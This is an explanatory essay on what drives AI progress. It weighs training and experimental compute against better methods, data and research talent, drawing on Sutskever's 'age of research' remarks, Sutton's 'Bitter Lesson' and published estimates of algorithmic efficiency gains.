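# Research talent, compute and demographics as drivers of AI progress

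## What does it mean to say that AI is back in an age of research?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computing power, data, methods for turning the two into a working system, and the people who devise those methods. Researchers have long disagreed about which matters most. The companies and countries with the most money, chips and electricity should lead if computing power matters most. But if new methods matter most, the lead should go to whoever has the best researchers, and a country's births, schools, immigration rules and universities would all affect its position in AI.

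In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever called for new methods in AI. Sutskever co-wrote AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the present boom, co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist, and now runs a startup named Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had gone through an "age of scaling" and was now returning to an "age of research" (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). Scaling here means improving models by using more compute and data with a largely unchanged method. Compute is the amount of computation available or used, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or, for whole data centres, in megawatts of power.

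### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier company is one whose models are among the most capable in the world. Most of these are large language models, a kind of neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and these models have billions or trillions of them. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the network works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into something useful. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the plain version that Sutskever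 describes, a model may take many thousands of steps before it gets a score, and that single score is the only feedback for all of them.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment published in early 2026, attributes recent advances to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. People are missing from that list only because they contribute through these three factors, by writing the algorithms, selecting the data and deciding what the computers should run.

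Compute has three uses. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one released model. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token, so a network with a trillion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens needs about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest training runs probably passed that mark in 2025. Experimental compute is used to test ideas. For example, a researcher with a new way of ordering the training data will train small models with and without the change and compare them. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, for customers or for the company's own research.

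Few companies publish how they split their compute. Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier company Anthropic, has described the industry's economics as resting on about half training and half inference, according to WaytoAGI, a Chinese site that summarised a February 2026 interview. That division does not count experiments separately. The shares also change. In a later 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed a shift of compute at the leading companies from inference to research and development. A company's total compute is therefore a poor guide to how many experiments its researchers can run.

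### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever dates the first age of research from 2012 to 2020. In those years people tinkered with networks and looked for interesting results. Then came GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and the scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's inputs and its prediction error, or loss. In a typical form,

L = L<sub>min</sub> + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

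where L is the loss, C is training compute, L<sub>min</sub> is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. With such a curve in hand, a company could spend ten times as much and know roughly what it would get. Sutskever thinks this explains why companies took to scaling so readily: it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas a company that pays for research can only send its researchers off to find something. He dates the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take, and says that the field is now in an age of research again, "just with big computers".

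These dates are loose. The International AI Safety Report describes compute as growing exponentially since 2012, so it also grew throughout the first age of research. Sutskever himself had dated the ages differently a year earlier, when he told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that "everyone is looking for the next thing". *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* also quotes that remark. The ages are therefore best read as a description of what most researchers spent their effort on.

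One reason Sutskever gives for the change is that data is finite. If a company increases model size and training text in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text, because compute rises with the product of the two. The supply of human writing does not grow that fast. Companies have responded by moving compute into reinforcement learning, which does not need new text. Sutskever had heard that some already used more compute for it than for pre-training, though his source was posts on Twitter. He objects that reinforcement learning yields little learning from each long attempt. He hesitates to call it scaling, and would rather ask whether it is the most productive use of compute.

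Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise poorly, meaning that they apply what they have learned to new situations much less well than people do. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique; the other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He says current models are like the first student, but more extreme. People can learn from much less practice, as when a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepts that evolution helps with driving, because it has given people good vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and that AI researchers could find it.

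This is an argument from analogy, and Sutskever himself acknowledges that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would weaken it. If they do, part of what looks like a missing idea could be missing compute. He also declined to describe the method he thinks is better, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely, so nobody can check that part. The observation he starts from has wider support. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the experts behind the international report found large gains in mathematics, programming and science alongside failures at simple tasks such as counting objects.

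He also argues that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", until there were more companies than ideas. He thinks research has two bottlenecks, ideas and the means to bring them to life, which include compute and engineering. In the 1990s people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. Now that computers are large, he thinks ideas have become the scarcer of the two. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, although he is sure it would make a difference. Under the scaling law, with α set to an illustrative 0.05, a hundred times more compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss. The law does not relate loss to what a model can do, so it cannot settle whether that reduction would be transformative.

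Sutskever holds that past discoveries needed few chips, but he grants that having much more compute helps a company that wants to build the very best system. When all companies work within the same paradigm, or basic approach, compute becomes one of the main differences between them. He also expects any new paradigm to spread, because once one company releases a product that uses it, the others will know that something different is possible and will try to work out how. If he is right, a better idea gives a company only a temporary lead, after which the amount of compute it has matters again.

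He also has a stake in the matter. At the time of the interview, SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than the companies it hopes to overtake, and its case to investors rests on the claim that ideas can make up for having less money.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known statement of the contrary view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Most researchers plan as if their computing power will stay fixed. In that case, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem, which helps for a while. But within a little more than the length of a typical project, much more computing power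 becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on expert knowledge.

Sutton gives four cases. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. Some 20 years later the same happened in Go, where the successful programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical models that did far more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Those networks have only a few general assumptions built in, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

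Sutton argues against only one kind of ingenuity, which is writing a researcher's own understanding of chess or speech into the program. Search, self-play and convolution were also human ideas, and the extra computation was of no use until somebody had them. Sutton doesn't estimate how much of the progress came from ideas and how much from computation. He also chooses his cases with hindsight, and leaves out general methods that had plenty of compute and still failed. His essay is well supported as advice on which sort of method to look for, but it is much less help in deciding whether to hire ten researchers or buy another thousand chips.

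Sutton and Sutskever are closer than their slogans suggest. Sutton wants systems that can discover things as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered, and Sutskever is looking for a better general way of learning. *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, a summary of the February 2026 interview with Amodei, even counts Sutton among those who doubt that scaling language models will produce human-like learning, because the models need trillions of tokens. The two differ more over the brain. Sutskever says his research taste, his sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, comes partly from taking the right inspiration from the brain, while Sutton warns researchers against building in "how we think we think". But Sutskever's examples, artificial neurons and learning from experience, are general mechanisms of the sort Sutton favours.

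Amodei is the clearer opponent of this view. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to the summary, the hypothesis is that progress depends much less on clever techniques than on raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and numerical stability. A company still needs skilled people to find good data and a training objective that scales, but on Amodei's view it does not need them to discover a new principle of learning.

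### Four questions in one

People disagree partly because "what drives progress" can mean at least four different questions. Someone may want to know what explains past gains, or why one company is ahead of another today. A manager or a government will more often ask how much one more unit of each input would add. A forecaster may ask which input limits progress, however much of the others is available.

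An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by a method factor. This factor is a compute-equivalent gain, so a value of 10 means that a company using the original method would need ten times the training compute to do as well. Two companies start out equal and follow different paths for five years.

| | Training compute | Method factor | Product |
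|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Company A after five years | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Company B after five years | 100 | 5 | 500 |

Company A's compute grew a hundredfold while its methods improved tenfold, so compute accounts for two of the three factors of ten in its past gain. But A and B have the same amount of training compute, so A's lead over B comes from its methods, which are twice as good.

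If company A spends another billion dollars on training compute, it goes from 100 units to 110 and the product rises by 10%. If it hires researchers instead, the method factor rises by only 5%, because its staff already have to wait for machines to test their ideas. If it buys experimental compute and shortens that wait, the method factor rises by 20%. Experimental compute is therefore the best purchase at this point, though it doesn't explain all past progress and may not explain A's lead over B. Suppose also that the world's text can support training runs of no more than 200 units. With its present methods, company A then can't raise the product above 2,000, however much it spends on chips. This limit holds until somebody finds a method that needs less data.

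Sutton's four cases are about past gains over several decades. Sutskever's concession that compute separates companies within a paradigm is about the gaps between them, while his doubts about a hundredfold increase are about what more of one input would add. His remarks on finite data and poor generalisation concern the ceiling. These claims could all be true together. Whether an age of research makes births and universities important depends on how much additional or better researchers would contribute with the compute they would have. Finding that compute produced most of the progress since 2012 would not show that they would contribute little. Nor would finding that the field has run short of ideas show that they would contribute a lot, since a new researcher without machines may be unable to test an idea.

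### The forecast after a year

Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". They would keep improving, he said, but would not become the kind of system that learns as well as a person. He expected such a system in 5 to 20 years. He did not say when current methods would peter out, and added that companies might earn enormous revenue even after they did. Three days after the interview appeared, he narrowed the claim. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he wrote that scaling current methods would continue to bring improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing.

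If the forecast meant an early slowdown, the evidence from 2026 is against it. At the start of the year, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains in ability were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning, and that pre-training was also still improving. Amodei described steady gains on mathematics contests and programming as companies extended this training, the same pattern that pre-training had shown. The evaluation organisation METR also found that the length of the software tasks models can complete was still growing quickly.

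When Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off, CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that pre-training was only one part of how companies develop a model. The reply held up well, because reinforcement learning supplied much of the next round of gains. But researchers had to develop a way to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before anyone could scale it. NVIDIA's (2026) announcement of an investment in SSI credits Sutskever with leading the research behind o1, OpenAI's first such model. The episode is therefore evidence against the idea that progress was about to stop, and some evidence that continued scaling depends on finding new things to scale.

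The narrower claim, that something important is missing, is harder to test. Sutskever thinks models differ from people in how much data and practice they need to learn, but most measurements record only what a trained model can do. SSI's own work might show whether he is right. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, the company is studying "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", and its July 2026 agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia is to raise its compute about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up". SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts its total funding at more than $7 billion. Nvidia invested after a private look at the research, but SSI had released no model, product or paper for outsiders to examine by 25 November 2026, according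 to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

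## How much of past progress came from compute and how much from better methods?

Engineers can measure compute by counting the operations in a training run. Better methods have no natural unit, so researchers measure them in compute too, using the compute-equivalent gain. This was the method factor in the example of companies A and B.

### Measuring a method in units of compute

To measure the gain from a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters), a researcher can first train a series of models with the old optimiser, each with more compute than the last, and plot a curve of loss against compute. The researcher then trains a model with the new optimiser, using 10<sup>18</sup> operations. If the old curve reaches the same loss only at 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the new optimiser has a gain of 3. A company that adopts it and also buys ten times as much compute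 will do as well as it would have with the old optimiser and thirty times as much compute. Because these factors multiply, researchers usually calculate shares of progress on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding.

The gain may change with size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of compute, f(C): the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old method at C. If both methods follow a scaling law, with constants A and α for the old one and B and β for the new one, and the same minimum loss, then

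f(C) = (A/B)<sup>1/β</sup> × C<sup>1 − α/β</sup>

When the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. When the new method has the larger exponent, its avoidable loss falls faster as compute grows, so the gain rises. A method whose gain changes with compute is called a scale-dependent improvement. The gain usually rises, so a researcher who tests such a method on small models will tend to underestimate how much it would help a company with a large data centre.

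### An estimate from published models

Early work on this question concerned image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt a series of published networks and found that, by 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012. For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on results that other researchers had already published. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text, the date and the loss on standard test texts. They then fitted a scaling law in which models and data become more productive every year:

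L = L<sub>min</sub> + A / (N e<sup>g(Y − Y₀)</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + B / (D e<sup>h(Y − Y₀)</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The rates g and h measure how fast better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. In the version that best predicted held-out models, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months).

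By Gundlach and colleagues' summary, better methods brought a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period, while the compute behind language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude. A factor of 22,000 is 4.3 orders of magnitude, so on a logarithmic scale methods supplied about 38% of the progress and compute about 62%. Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more. Their figures cover only pre-training.

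The weak point is the assumption that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that methods differ between companies, and that a company decides how far to scale after seeing how well its methods work in small tests. If the companies with the best methods can beat the others with modest amounts of data, some of the lowest losses will belong to models trained on little data. Data will then look less useful than it is, and the fitted law will attribute too much progress to the passage of time. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the law will attribute too little progress to the passage of time.

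Some evidence points to the first pattern. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit to published models. Whitfill calculates that if selection explained the whole difference, the estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high, and methods would have doubled in efficiency about every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two results could differ for many other reasons. In simulations where methods improved by 45% a year, the standard approach gave an estimate of either 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better methods were used with more data or less.

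### Looking for the inventions behind the number

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000 to actual inventions. They began with a small model of 3.6 million parameters built as a transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. In a procedure called ablation, they swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss.

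Most of the gains were small. The modern optimiser gave a factor of 1.67 over the plain one. Changing the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range, gave up to 1.87. A newer way of telling the model each word's position gave 1.44, a newer activation function gave 1.17, and changing the schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments made little difference. Multiplied together with the gain from the move to the transformer, these should have given 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Separate tests exaggerate what each replacement contributed, perhaps because an old component does worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for.

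Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token, brought the total to about 76, roughly 290 times short of 22,000. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) had also found modest gains of around 1.7 times from individual components, and had suggested that major design changes might help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested that suggestion directly.

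They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the usual design for language before 2017. It reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. Within the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Without the improvements made since 2017, the transformer's exponent was 0.089, so those improvements barely changed it.

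The team identified a second scale-dependent change, this time by calculation. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model named Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice reduced efficiency only a little in small models and more in large ones.

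Extending both results to the compute of 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, gives a 352-fold gain for switching from LSTMs to transformers and a 3.7-fold gain for the Chinchilla correction. The other changes in the reconstruction contribute a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total still differs from the older estimate by a factor of 6.5. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, all these methods together may give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

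The LSTM runs stopped at around 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the 2023 figure depends on extending a straight line across five orders of magnitude, where a small error in slope produces a large error at the far end. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while holding the curve at its measured value at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM slope may well be too shallow, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. The ranking of the causes is more reliable than the total, because the two large changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in all of these tests.

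Some evidence suggests that the share of scale-dependent improvements is even higher. The reconstruction counts mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that estimate larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the other of 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

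If so, the rate of progress in methods depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs. The same series shows no progress after the first model when measured against ordinary transformers, with the gain over them held at a constant factor of 2. Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year. The companies only buy more compute, which increases the efficiency gain from an old invention.

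### Better data

Loss on a fixed test text is a poor measure of improvements in training data, because it depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, instead measured performance on ten fairly easy question-answering benchmarks. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, using the newest data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and using the newest recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. The combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, which is far less than the 44 times that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

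The newer collections start from much more of the web and filter it more strictly, for instance with a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. This may help small models most, because they can learn only a limited amount, while a large model can benefit from the quantity of text even when its quality is mediocre. Patel and Han therefore warn against applying their ratio to frontier models. They also doubt that better recipes mainly saved compute. They think much of the work on model design went into letting developers train larger networks on more chips without the run failing, and an experiment on small networks doesn't measure that benefit.

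Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues more broadly that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Millidge compares Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Much of that material targeted the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that.

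Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, also makes it harder to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, gives the example of DistilBERT. This early distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count the small model's compute but not the teacher's, so the reduction looks like the result of a better method.

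### Differences between companies

A comparison of eras cannot show whether some companies have better methods than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of ability is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice examination across many academic subjects. They estimated the regression

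ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β<sub>c</sub> log₁₀ c + δ<sub>t</sub> + ν<sub>j</sub> + ε

where y is a model's score after a correction for guessing and c is its training compute. The term δ<sub>t</sub> captures whatever improved for all developers by period t, ν<sub>j</sub> captures the lasting advantage of developer j, and ε is what remains for the individual model. The estimate of β<sub>c</sub> is 0.79, which means that ten times more compute would lift a score of 50% to about 69%.

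Dividing any other effect by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The effect of the last period is 0.69, so shared progress in under two years had the same effect as using 10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup>, or about 7.5, times the compute. The most efficient developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as small developers did. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

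These differences mattered much less at the frontier. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90%.

A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. The factor of 5,000 from compute is 3.70 orders of magnitude, and the factor of 7.5 is 0.88. If these were the only two sources of progress, compute would account for 3.70/4.58, or about 81%. This calculation leaves out the developer and model effects. It also breaks down the improvement from one model to another, whereas the published percentages break down each model's performance separately.

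Both numbers in the calculation are uncertain. OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure of 5,000 rests on an outside estimate. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates. In that version, the best late model was DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compute had grown only about 80 times. With shared progress still at 7.5 times, compute's share in the rough calculation falls to 68%. They report that scaling still dominates in this version, but the contributions they list do not add up to the total they print.

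The 7.5 figure also depends heavily on which models go into the regression. Applying the same conversion to the coefficients for the 122 models from major developers gives a factor of about 2. For the 61 of those models that used the most compute, it gives about 51. The 7.5 figure is therefore not a measured constant of the period, least of all for frontier models.

The estimates for individual frontier companies are no firmer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are estimated to be roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but the standard errors are almost as large as the effects. The estimates are firm for companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers.

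Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developers explain about 14%, shared progress explains little, and 47% is specific to individual models. Compute's share is much higher at the frontier because the leading companies increased their compute so fast. At a modest level of ability, however, better methods greatly reduced the compute needed. The amount required to score 15% on the examination fell by a factor of 50 between an early Google model and a later Nvidia one, and shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to that reduction.

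### Estimates for 2026

The regression ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models such as o1, because Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. It therefore omits the method behind much of the following year's progress. When they added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Ho's Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that the gain from the first reasoning models was about 10 times on science and mathematics benchmarks.

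Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that, counting post-training, the training compute needed for a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Part of the evidence is that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad examination, which implies efficiency gains of 2 to 5 times a year. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which Ho thought was more likely due to better data than to scale-dependent methods. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a reason to doubt the guess. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, though their designs are not that different.

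Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list this guess beside earlier estimates of 3 and 3.5 times a year, and note that reliable compute figures are scarce for models released since 2024. They also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700 times between 2019 and 2026, which works out at about 2.5 times a year. The same review gives 4 to 5 times a year for the growth of training compute since 2010. Taking 4.5 times as a common yardstick, the estimates imply very different shares for methods:

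| Estimate | Coverage | Gain per year from methods and data | Implied share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 23% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 33% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 42% |
| Epoch AI | All training, early 2026 | about 10 times | 60% |

The last column is again an illustration, because the rows cover different periods and kinds of training. Ho's interval alone runs from 32% to 72%. Compute was probably the larger source of progress up to 2023, and at the frontier up to early 2025. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say which has been larger since then.

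### Does a large share for compute leave little for talent?

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute. Their evidence supports this conclusion, but it does not show that researchers matter little.

Nearly every model in their data is a transformer. The regression's constant and its slope on compute therefore already include whatever the transformer contributed, and none of it appears as progress in methods, even though researchers had to invent it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who still used LSTMs and the older advice on model size in 2023 would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute to match one who used transformers and the newer advice. Small groups of people made both discoveries, which are why compute achieved so much that year.

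For the same reason, no calculation can cleanly divide the credit between methods and compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77 times at 2017 compute levels to more than 350 times at 2023 levels. That increase required both the invention of the transformer and the additional compute. An analyst can credit it to methods, by using a single average rate, or to compute, by measuring every method at one fixed size, and the data give no reason to prefer either choice.

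Comparing companies can also understate the value of something they all have. If every frontier company employs excellent researchers, differences in talent will explain little of the gap between their models, even though a company without such researchers could not compete. And if investors give the most money to the companies with the best researchers, a regression may attribute some of those researchers' achievements to compute. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because companies take into account how good their methods are when choosing how much compute to use.

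The 61-fold difference between developers doesn't measure talent either. A company may look efficient because it bought better data, distilled a larger model or trained on material that resembles the test. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, learned largely from synthetic text. There is also a 41-fold difference between models from a single company. Many of the same people often worked on those models, so most of that difference must reflect each model's purpose, how its developers tuned it, and chance.

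Scale dependence also limits what good researchers can achieve without enough compute. Using an earlier version of the reconstruction, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from better methods between 2017 and 2025, along the actual path of compute, with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from the transformer. If future improvements also depend on scale, an idea will be worth more to a company with a large data centre than to a university laboratory, and the company will have good reason to pay more for researchers who might have it.

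## How much compute does it take to find and prove a new idea?

The company with the largest data centre may gain the most from a good idea, but another company may find it first. Sutskever thinks research needs some compute, but that it is "far from obvious" that it needs the largest amount anyone has. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AlexNet took two GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. He added that the reasoning method in o1 was arguably not the heaviest user of compute.

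### The chips behind famous discoveries

Sutskever is right about AlexNet, which he built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. They trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 chips for five to six days, according to *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019). His limit of 64 for the transformer is higher than necessary. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, reports that they trained their models on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The smaller version took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days.

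Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations across all the models in the transformer paper, including the ablations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give typical speeds and rental prices for more recent chips. At those rates, one chip could repeat all the experiments in 32 to 75 hours, for about $50 to $225. The team certainly ran more experiments than it published, and a note in the paper credits one author with evaluating "countless model variants". But even if the published experiments were only 1% of the total, the bill today would be at most about $22,500, far less than the cost of the eight authors' time.

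Experiments at this size were also enough to show that the transformer was good at translation. On a standard test of translation from English to German, even the smaller version beat every published system, including those that combined several models. From English to French, the larger version beat the best single model while using less than a quarter as much training compute. But experiments on eight chips could not establish the much larger claim that the transformer would also be the best design for a general language model.

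Reasoning models fit Sutskever's argument less well. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, that cost no more than $300,000. But *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that this was only 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. The low cost therefore depended on already having a strong pre-trained model.

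### Safe Superintelligence's arithmetic

Dwarkesh Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that researchers came to rely on it because it kept working as they tried it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI's researchers, if they had 50 ideas, could tell the next transformer from a brittle idea without as much compute as their rivals.

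Sutskever answered that SSI's research compute was "really not that small". SSI had raised $3 billion and its rivals much more, but he said the rivals also need compute to serve customers, pay a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and devote much of their research to product features. He said this leaves them with much closer to what SSI has for research, but he gave no figures.

Patel replied that, by public estimates, a company like OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said the comparison depends on what a company does with its compute. He said his rivals split theirs across more projects and more kinds of data, such as images and sound.

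The first part of this answer is inconsistent with OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion on inference, which leaves about $5 billion for everything else. If SSI had spent all of its $3 billion on compute over three years, it would have had $1 billion a year. Epoch AI also cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025, which would widen the gap from about five times to about nine.

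If OpenAI had divided that $9 billion equally among nine programmes, SSI would still have matched the spending on each by working on only one. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI divides its compute. Counting each programme separately also makes SSI look better off than it was, because a programme inside a large company can use what the others find out.

### Having an idea, showing that it works, and showing that it works at scale

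Sutskever's examples show how little compute people needed to have an idea and demonstrate it. Patel was asking about the later task of establishing that the idea still works in a much larger model.

Having an idea takes almost no compute. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote the transformer paper, proposed replacing recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, with a mechanism called self-attention. Coming up with a proposal like this mostly takes the researcher's time and training, although it usually builds on results that other people used compute to obtain.

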